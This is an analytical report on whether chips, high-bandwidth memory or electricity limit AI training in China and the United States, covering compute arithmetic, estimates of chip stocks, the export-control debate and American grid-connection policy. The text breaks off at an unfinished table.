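# What limits AI training in China and in the United States

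## How chips, memory and electricity set the size of a training run

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude gains its abilities in a training run, a single long computation in which the model learns from data. Developers in China and the United States both want larger runs because these have generally produced more capable models. Chinese developers have plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips. American developers buy far more chips but then have to wait for power, grid connections and permits.

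By rough estimates, China has an advantage in electricity and the United States has a much larger one in chips. The research institute Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, expected American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of generating capacity in the United States but 2.5% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as its American counterpart Nvidia.

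### The size of a run

Engineers measure a run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single sums or multiplications of decimal numbers. Recent runs at the frontier take around 10^26 of them, according to Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, last updated in July 2026. If everyone on Earth did one a second, the job would last about 400 million years. Four quantities multiply to give the total:

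run size = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. NVIDIA lists its speed on 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that training rarely uses. Without it the peak is half as high, 989 trillion. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real run achieves, here 40%, and 90 days come to 7.8 million seconds. So:

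100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Real training runs have been on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s. Under the assumptions above, that would take nearly five months.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. The 40% comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 38 to 43% for a run on up to 16,000 H100s. Many training jobs have lower utilisation. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training jobs on a set of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. Engineers consider 35 to 50% healthy. They also found that developers' own figures can be wrong. The software for one job on 288 chips overcounted the model's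 arithmetic and reported 54%, while hardware counters showed 26%.

Much of the loss occurs because arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. The chips in a cluster, a group networked closely enough to work on one run, must keep exchanging results. At 20% utilization instead of 40%, the cluster in the example would deliver 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as half as many chips would deliver at 40%.

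A developer with too few chips can also run them for longer. Extending a run from 90 days to 180 doubles the compute it uses. But the compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace it grows by about half during the extra 90 days. The longer run still narrows the gap, but each further extension of the same length helps less.

### From chips to megawatts

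The size of the cluster also determines how much electricity it needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but it sits in a server with ordinary processors, network cards and fans, which also use power. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* puts the maximum for a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres adds 14% for switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, and a further 20 to 40% for cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply.

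| 100,000 H100s | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, at 700 watts | | 70 MW |
| With the rest of each server | 1.82 | 127 MW |
| With switches and other computing equipment | 1.14 | 145 MW |
| With cooling and losses | 1.2 to 1.4 | 174 to 203 MW |

A simpler formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* skips the third step, allows less for cooling, and gives about 145 megawatts for the whole site. By either calculation, less than half of the power reaches the chips. That is also true of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, for which Epoch AI calculates total power at 2.44 times that of the chips alone. Average consumption is lower than these peaks, typically 60 to 80% of a site's capacity according to Epoch AI, but the owner still has to secure the full capacity.

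Each chip of a given type therefore needs a nearly fixed amount of power, which for an H100 is at most about two kilowatts of site capacity. A developer with 100,000 H100s and 100 megawatts can run about half of them, which gives it the same size cluster as a developer that has 50,000 H100s and 200 megawatts, more power than it needs.

### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip, as sold, is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor die, also called the logic die, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed them to the processor. Both sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires that connect them. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins these parts. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for instance, combines two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

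A fast processor needs fast memory to keep it busy. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second but move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second in and out of its memory, so it must perform almost 300 operations for each byte it moves or its arithmetic units go idle. Ordinary memory on a circuit board has too few connections to the processor to move data that fast.

A surplus of one part cannot make up for a shortage of another. A chip built to the Blackwell pattern needs two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, so a factory with 1,000 dies and 3,200 stacks has enough dies for 500 chips but enough memory for only 400. It can make 400 chips, with 200 dies left over. If it has packaging capacity for only 300, it can make only 300. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, a finished die goes through one to four weeks of testing and cutting, then about eight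 weeks of packaging, assembly and final tests. Packaging cannot begin until the HBM arrives, and a failure at that stage can ruin both the die and the memory.

A chip designer who cannot get enough HBM can switch to a more available kind of memory, but the chip will then move data more slowly. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. One has HBM that moves 4 trillion bytes per second. The other moves 1.6 trillion, and Epoch AI infers that it uses a slower, more available kind of memory. Huawei intends the slower version for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved.

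### Adding up different chips

Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, without sparsity, by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. (This is twice the 16-bit figure in the worked example, because shorter numbers take less work.) The faster version of the Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100.

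The H100e measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed, not its memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within American export rules, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts these as only 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving users, because its memory is unusually fast. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

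The H100e unit also leaves out software, but this omission causes an error in the other direction. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI, which recounts the episode, thinks Huawei's chips probably achieve less in practice than their H100e figure implies. For training, at least, a count in H100e is more likely to overstate the Chinese stock than to understate it.

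Weaker chips need more electricity for the same computing power, which is tolerable where electricity is plentiful. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) on 170 megawatts before cooling, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. Both estimates are based largely on satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch forecasts a much wider gap in 2028 as newer chips arrive, with about 2.5 kilowatts per H100e at the Huawei site and 0.44 at Google's.

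### Which shortage binds

An input is the binding constraint when more of it would allow a larger training run and more of the others would not. In the factory with 3,200 stacks of HBM and ample packaging, memory is the binding constraint, so another thousand processor dies would not help. Extra memory helps only up to 4,000 stacks, because at that point the factory also runs out of dies.

The main constraint can therefore change over time. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production in 2026, but expects the weaker performance of each chip to matter more by 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand and Nvidia's chips pull further ahead. Developers can also partly substitute one input for another. An American developer who cannot get more power can replace old chips with more efficient ones, and a Chinese developer who cannot buy efficient chips can connect more of the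 weaker ones and pay for the extra electricity.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about a country or a single developer. ChinaTalk estimates the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, based mostly on data through 2025. That is 28 times the cluster in the worked example, but no developer can use all of it for one run. More than a third is in data centres that Chinese companies use remotely, many of them in Southeast Asia, and the rest is a mixture of legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese designs under many owners. OpenAI alone could use about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The American total also overstates what one developer can use, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only about 10 to 15% of the world's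 working AI compute.

Even one company's chips do not form a single cluster. In Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Blackwell chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack. Developers can spread a run over several data centres, but each link between sites adds a possible point of failure, and Epoch AI expected training at a single site to remain the norm for about two years. The leading sites held about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the largest would hold 1.4 million in 2026.

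So a country can have enough of a resource overall while its developers are short of it. AI takes only a few percent of the electricity that Americans use in a year, yet Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have delayed AI companies there. The main difficulty is getting a large amount of power to one site by a certain date. The price of electricity matters little because it is small compared with the cost of hardware. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site in the worked example would cost about $5.5 billion, two-thirds of it for servers and networks. In China the opposite can happen, and a site that has its building, cooling and power line may still have to wait for chips.

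### Other claims on the same chips

A developer uses only some of its chips for the run that produces its next model. Researchers need others for experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases, and the company also needs chips for inference, which means answering customers' requests. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI.

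The final training run is a small part of research and development spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI's spending in 2024 with that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed theirs when they went public. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If OpenAI's share was similar in 2025, final runs accounted for about a twentieth of its total compute spending that year. Their share of FLOP was probably somewhat higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently.

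A developer with few chips can therefore copy what has worked elsewhere, skip many of the experiments and put more of its stock into the final run. MiniMax's higher share would fit that account, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models. Three companies are too few to show whether developers with few chips generally do this. The figures do show that a developer's largest run need not be proportional to its stock of chips. A developer with a tenth of a rival's chips could match the rival's largest run for a while, but it would have fewer chips left for research or for serving customers.

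Training has also begun to overlap with inference. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts receive. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American developer Reflection spent four weeks on this stage with 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and its model produced more than 100 million attempts. Generating an attempt is the same work as answering a user, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for this stage than for the earlier ones. Fast memory therefore matters more at this stage than a chip's peak speed would suggest.

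## The view that chips hold China back and will go on doing so

Many American analysts expect a shortage of computing power to hold Chinese developers back for the rest of the decade, however much electricity they have. Three works make the case in detail. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for Epoch AI, concentrates on manufacturing and software. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the output of Huawei and Nvidia. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that the American lead in compute would last at least through 2027 and 2028, when the group expected AI to start greatly speeding up its own development.

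### Weaker chips and fewer of them

McGuire compared the best chips that Nvidia and Huawei expected to sell, using plans both companies published in 2025. On the measure of speed that American export rules use, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, due in 2026, score lower than its older Ascend 910C. Part of that drop may come from the measure, which does not count the extra speed that the 950, unlike the 910C, gains on 8-bit numbers.

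Huawei's stated strategy is to make up for weaker chips with larger numbers of them. McGuire tested this with deliberately generous assumptions, starting from twice the highest public estimate of Huawei's output in 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chips, high scenario | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
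| Huawei's number of chips as a share of Nvidia's | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei gains on Nvidia every year in the number of chips it makes but still falls behind in total computing power, which is the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. If Huawei made 40% as many chips as Nvidia in 2027, each a seventeenth as powerful, it would produce about 2% as much computing power. McGuire considered half that number of chips closer to the likely outcome, which would reduce the share to 1%.

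These were forecasts, but newer estimates are similar. Feith (Hudson Institute, 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as all American chip designers combined. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at perhaps 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in July 2025, and that memory speeds had also been rising faster in China. So the gap per chip had been narrowing for years when McGuire forecast that it would widen. The finding and the forecast can both be right, since the forecast depends on chips that neither company had yet released. DeepSeek's engineers measured the 910C at about 60% of the H100's speed, below the 76% implied by the chips' specifications.

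### The machines and memory that China cannot buy

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep those machines out of China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes most of Huawei's chips, has to use older machines. According to McGuire, this has left SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020.

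The older machines reduce the number of chips as well as their speed. They must print a single layer in several passes to draw such fine circuits. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that this severely lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman cite yields below 50% at SMIC and 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC. At those rates, SMIC has to process more than 1.8 times as much silicon as TSMC for each working chip.

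China is also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. McGuire reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have obtained as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finished only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM.

Chinese developers have also preferred Nvidia's software, which is twelve years older than Huawei's and crashes less. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve customers with Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman conclude that China can still train frontier models, but at a cost high enough to put it at a substantial disadvantage until at least 2030.

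### Higher prices and smaller budgets

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. It expects the premium to grow if Washington closes loopholes and China relies more on its own factories. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked chips, already needs about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, even with processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

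Chinese companies also spend less on AI chips, about a quarter as much as American companies in 2025, according to reports cited by the AI Futures Project. If they would pay American prices without the sanctions, they now pay 1.6 times what American companies pay, so their spending buys 16% as much compute. The group estimates China's existing stock of compute at 20% of America's, so purchases at that rate would not close the gap and might widen it slightly.

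The premium comes mostly from the controls, not from high costs in China generally. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimated the cost of data centres in both countries and found that American ones deliver more AI per dollar. But it found that unrestricted access to Nvidia's H200, a more capable variant of the H100, would make the two countries extremely close in raw performance.

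The difference in total investment is larger than the difference in chip purchases. Goldman Sachs, whose forecast McGuire cites, expected American cloud companies to outspend their Chinese competitors nine to one in 2027, up from seven to one in late 2025. Company plans are consistent with that. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. By June, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) put spending by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion for the year, about 2% of American GDP.

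Analysts disagree about why Chinese companies spend so little. McGuire says they cannot buy the chips. Chan thinks they are also short of capital. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which supports Chan's view. If McGuire is right, export controls are keeping spending low, and it would rise quickly without them. He calculated that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any one year before 2028 or 2029.

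### Each country's share of the world's compute

How far behind China is overall depends on what analysts count. The AI Futures Project estimated shares of the world's advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides computing power by owner, while Epoch AI's newer work on imports (October 2026) divides it by the country where the chips ended up.

| Estimate | Date | United States | China |
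|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | Over 70%, in five companies | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, by destination | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

Epoch AI estimates who owns the leading chips by taking sales figures and assigning the chips to buyers using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' figures and evidence on data centres. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Adding them would raise the 5% to roughly 7.5%.

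Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where advanced AI chips go. This is possible because almost all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026). Epoch AI then adds the chips that China makes itself. According to the same report, China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their computing power, because so many of its chips are weaker models.

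A third method, counting known clusters, gives a similar American share. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. Such counts probably miss more clusters in China than in the United States, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds.

The American advantage is therefore about five to one on the AI Futures Project's figures, seven to one on the customs data, and nine to one according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The AI Futures Project expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027, but the United States has since gained share. 何 reports that it took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026.

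### From a national lead to a lead for one developer

Because each country's chips have many owners, the country with the smaller stock could still have the largest single project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and gives two-thirds of them to one national project. That project has 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. Pooling cuts the American advantage from a factor of five to a factor of two or less, which is why the group forecast that China would trail by only three to six months.

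The group also thinks China could not make up the difference with more researchers, partly because discoveries leak between companies and countries, and partly because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model of AI research, having a thousand times as many top-quality researchers, with no extra compute, makes progress only 25 times faster. A Chinese advantage of two to four times would then matter little. The figure of 25 comes from the model, though, and nobody has observed a comparable increase in researchers.

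Some Chinese developers also say that a lack of chips holds them back. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint, most recently in the paper that accompanied its V3.2 model in December 2025. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, then called Zhipu in China, has said that the gap with American models may be widening. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and lack compute, but it competes with them and stands to gain from tighter controls.

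### Whether the controls build up China's own industry

The main objection is that export controls push China to develop the industry it lacks. Chan argues that the first Trump administration's action against Huawei and the wider chip controls of 2022 and 2023 led Chinese policymakers to prioritize self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. Nvidia held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese designs made up 41% of it in 2025. Huawei was planning to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon was planning to make 500,000 chips. Chinese developers now also help these companies improve their software. Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

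The 41% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies' market share rises whenever Nvidia's sales fall, even if they make no more chips than before. China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It founded SMIC in 2000 and in 2014 set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030, as Chan himself points out. Relaxing the controls might therefore do little to stop its effort to build one.

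Defenders of the controls also reply that China's chip industry was never the main target. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to limit China's access to the compute that advanced AI needs. On that view, a lead in AI now may justify accepting a stronger Chinese chip industry later. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if the United States enforces the rules strictly and extends them to more equipment and components. But it concedes that China will be in a strong position if the rapid acceleration of AI comes only in the 2030s. Much of its disagreement with Chan is therefore about which years matter most.

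### What would have to be true

The argument assumes that neither clever engineering nor learning from American models can make up for a large shortage of compute. It also assumes that the compute used in frontier training runs will keep growing as fast as it has, because otherwise a developer could stay near the frontier with fewer new chips. Finally, it assumes that American developers will find enough electricity for the chips they buy, which the AI Futures Project expects them to do through 2028, and that Chinese manufacturers will not replace foreign memory and chipmaking machines before the 2030s.

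For this view to hold, foreign chips would also have to remain scarce in China. Beijing has limited imports, which McGuire regards as a negotiating tactic, but American policy matters more and has changed direction within a year. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once in November 2026. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group considers one future in which Washington bargains the export controls away and another in which it enforces them firmly, but thinks something in between is more likely.

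## The view that electricity will decide the contest in China's favour

The opposing view is that a power shortage takes longer to fix than a chip shortage. Chips improve every year or two, and a country that lacks them can stockpile foreign ones or learn to make its own. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years to build. China already generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. If it catches up in chips before the United States catches up in power, it will be able to run more chips than the United States.

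OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, describe this as a danger that Washington can still avert. Elon Musk expects it to happen.

### Two warnings and a prediction

OpenAI calls the difference in new power capacity between China and the United States an "electron gap". It used the phrase in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a plan for American infrastructure, and again that October in a letter to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year and said that the United States could not keep its advantage in AI if the gap persisted. As an example of American slowness, he cited a power line in the Midwest that took 13 years to complete.

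Schmidt (2025) had made a similar case to a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2025. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said that the United States still had an edge, but that China was investing heavily in both AI and its grid. Without modernisation, he argued, the American energy system would become "the Achilles heel of our AI ambitions". Companies were already discussing data centres of up to 10 gigawatts. At the hearing, according to Futurism's *Power Hungry*, he cited forecasts that the industry would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. He also said that if China reached superintelligence first, the global balance of power would change.

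Musk went further in a podcast interview in January 2026, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He expected Chinese electricity output to pass three times the American level that year, and thought China would "figure out the chips". He also thought catching up would get easier because chipmakers are running out of room to improve. He estimated that moving from 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre manufacturing brings a gain of only about 10%. He concluded that, on current trends, "China will far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute".

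Musk repeated the argument at Davos the same month, warning that the United States could soon make more chips than it could turn on, as Fortune's *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* reports. In July he said there was a "good chance" that Chinese companies would lead in AI at some point and that he expected China to build its own lithography machines, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

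His date for China reaching three times American output is almost certainly too early, because going from 2.4 times to three times in one year would require China's output to grow about 25% more than America's. He also gives no date for China's lead in computing power, so that prediction is hard to test.

Musk's point about chips conflicts with McGuire's forecast that Nvidia's advantage per chip will widen. Both could be right, because Musk was counting only the gain from finer circuits. In the same interview he said that a newer design could get ten times the output from the same 5-nanometre factory. Better designs would help Chinese companies with older factories, but Nvidia can improve its designs too, and it has access to better factories.

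Stockpiling also has limits. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a stock of chips just large enough for a frontier run this year would provide only a fifth of the compute needed for one next year.

### The argument in the Chinese press

Chinese state media present abundant power as a result of how China is governed. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, Li (2026) argues that a country's AI is limited by its weakest input. Li argues that in America this is electricity, which keeps the country from making full use of its better chips and models. China's unified grid has 43 ultra-high-voltage lines that carry cheap power from the interior to the cities. American companies are building private power plants instead, such as a 7.65-gigawatt gas plant for a data-centre site in Texas, but Li thinks these cannot keep up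 with demand.

Li cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American grid operators will serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 gigawatts that data-centre developers have requested. That would still be at least 280 gigawatts, roughly ten times what Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need in late 2027. AI data centres could therefore have enough power even if most requests go unserved, provided that the power arrives in time.

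In November 2026, the state magazine Beijing Review published a more cautious version of this view, Andrey Pochelyntsev's *The Race to Power AI*. Pochelyntsev praises China's policy of moving training to its western regions, where building and running a data centre costs 50 to 70% as much as in the east. He also reports an IEA estimate that coal supplies about 70% of the electricity used by Chinese data centres.

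The economist Andy Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, expects AI models to become interchangeable, like steel. Companies would then compete on the cost of running them, and Xie believes electricity is the largest part of that cost. This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's view that reaching superintelligence first is decisive.

Xie's premise about costs also looks wrong. He puts the cost of Chinese solar power at about two cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would pay about $175 million. If an American competitor paid eight cents, its bill would be $700 million, so the Chinese site would save roughly $525 million a year. But on Epoch AI's figures, servers and networks for a gigawatt cost about $25 billion, or $5 billion a year over five years. The saving is about a tenth of that, so an American site whose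 hardware did 15% more work for the same money would more than make up for it.

### How the argument entered American policy

Politicians in Washington were making the comparison with China before OpenAI's letter arrived. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, which let agencies use emergency procedures to approve energy projects. *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), a memo that congressional staff wrote in March for a House hearing on data centres and power, opens with America's "fierce competition" with China. Schmidt testified to a different committee the following week. Its chairman, Guthrie (2025), explained in *Opening Statement* that he had heard Schmidt present a book at the Library of Congress and decided that all of Congress should hear him.

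The White House adopted the comparison in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which contrasted decades of stagnation in American energy capacity with the rapid growth of China's grid. The plan only made recommendations, but on the same day Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to make federal land available and to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and for the power lines and plants that serve them. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. In September it started Speed to Power, a programme to get large transmission and generation projects built faster.

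The Action Plan also called on companies to tell the government which regulations hindered them, according to Axios (2025), and Lehane wrote his letter in response. OpenAI therefore gave a slogan and a numerical target to an existing policy.

However, a federal permit does not give a data centre a grid connection. In much of the United States, regional operators run the transmission network under rules, called tariffs, that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees, while states regulate electricity sales to customers. On 23 October 2025, four days before OpenAI's letter, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider common rules for connecting large loads, generally those above 20 megawatts. FERC asked for comments on two main ideas. Customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is under strain could get a faster review, perhaps within 60 days, and large customers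 could have to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

FERC began with individual regions, according to its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). In December 2025 it told PJM, the largest American grid operator, to write clear rules for data centres built beside power plants. In January 2026 it approved a scheme for large loads proposed by another operator, SPP.

On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules or reform them. The orders did not themselves change any tariff, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Energy analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy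 Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought that letting the operators propose their own rules would protect FERC, for the time being, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority.

Federal and state jurisdiction conflicted again in October, when FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large customers who did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected it because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November five grid operators submitted reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM now wants to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators concentrated on flexible use of power, rules for customers who bring their own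 capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Most of the new rules were still proposals more than a year after Wright's request.

### Who gains from the argument and who disputes it

OpenAI would benefit directly from much of what Lehane requested, which supports critics who see the electron gap as an argument for subsidy and deregulation. He asked for government loans and grants for manufacturers, faster permits under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, and uniform rules for data centres' backup generators. He also asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. Extending the credit would add no generating capacity and would increase demand for power by encouraging more data centres. His request to support American makers of transformers addresses the problem more directly,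 since he reports that critical grid equipment now often takes more than two years to arrive.

The target of 100 gigawatts a year is also far larger than AI's own needs. It is more than three times what Epoch AI expected all American AI data centres to require in late 2027. The forecasts Schmidt cited add up to 96 gigawatts by 2030, which is less than OpenAI's target for one year. Lehane answers that the new capacity would also cover ordinary growth in demand and replace power plants that close.

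Musk has a commercial interest too. Tesla and SpaceX are both expanding in solar power, and he wants to launch 100 gigawatts of solar-powered AI satellites a year, a plan that makes more sense if power on the ground stays scarce. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that flat American electricity output is a policy choice the country could change. He attributes it partly to regulation and partly to economics. Companies had less reason to build power plants before AI raised demand, so past growth may be a poor guide to what the United States can do. The case for China is stronger on transmission lines, because new American lines still need permits and local consent even when demand is high.

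Local consent for data centres is becoming harder to get in the United States. Li cites research by Data Center Watch and Carbon Direct which found that community opposition blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars of projects there in 2025. Pochelyntsev notes that data centres became a heated issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, with voters worried about household electricity prices, water and the environment. Fortune (2025) had warned that electricity prices could rise sharply for everyone else as large users competed for limited power.

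Lehane replies that OpenAI designs its data centres to use less power, or even return some to the grid, when demand peaks. Making large customers pay for grid upgrades, as Wright proposed, would also protect households from part of the cost, but they would still face higher prices if demand for electricity grew faster than supply.

People who accept the idea of a race still disagree about what to build. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, testified at the same hearing as Schmidt. In *Testimony of David M. Turk* (2025), he agreed that the United States must not lose, but concluded that it should keep every tool that could bring new power quickly. According to Fortune, wind and solar projects are among the fastest ways to add capacity, and ending their tax breaks would probably slow construction. China plans to get two-thirds of its new capacity from renewable sources between 2026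 and 2030. The administration cites China's growth, but by ending those tax breaks it is making that growth harder to copy.

### What national figures leave out

The most basic objection is that a country's total electricity supply does not show how much power its AI developers can use. China's position looks very different depending on the measure:

| Measure | China | United States | China as a multiple of the United States | Source |
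|---|---|---|---|---|
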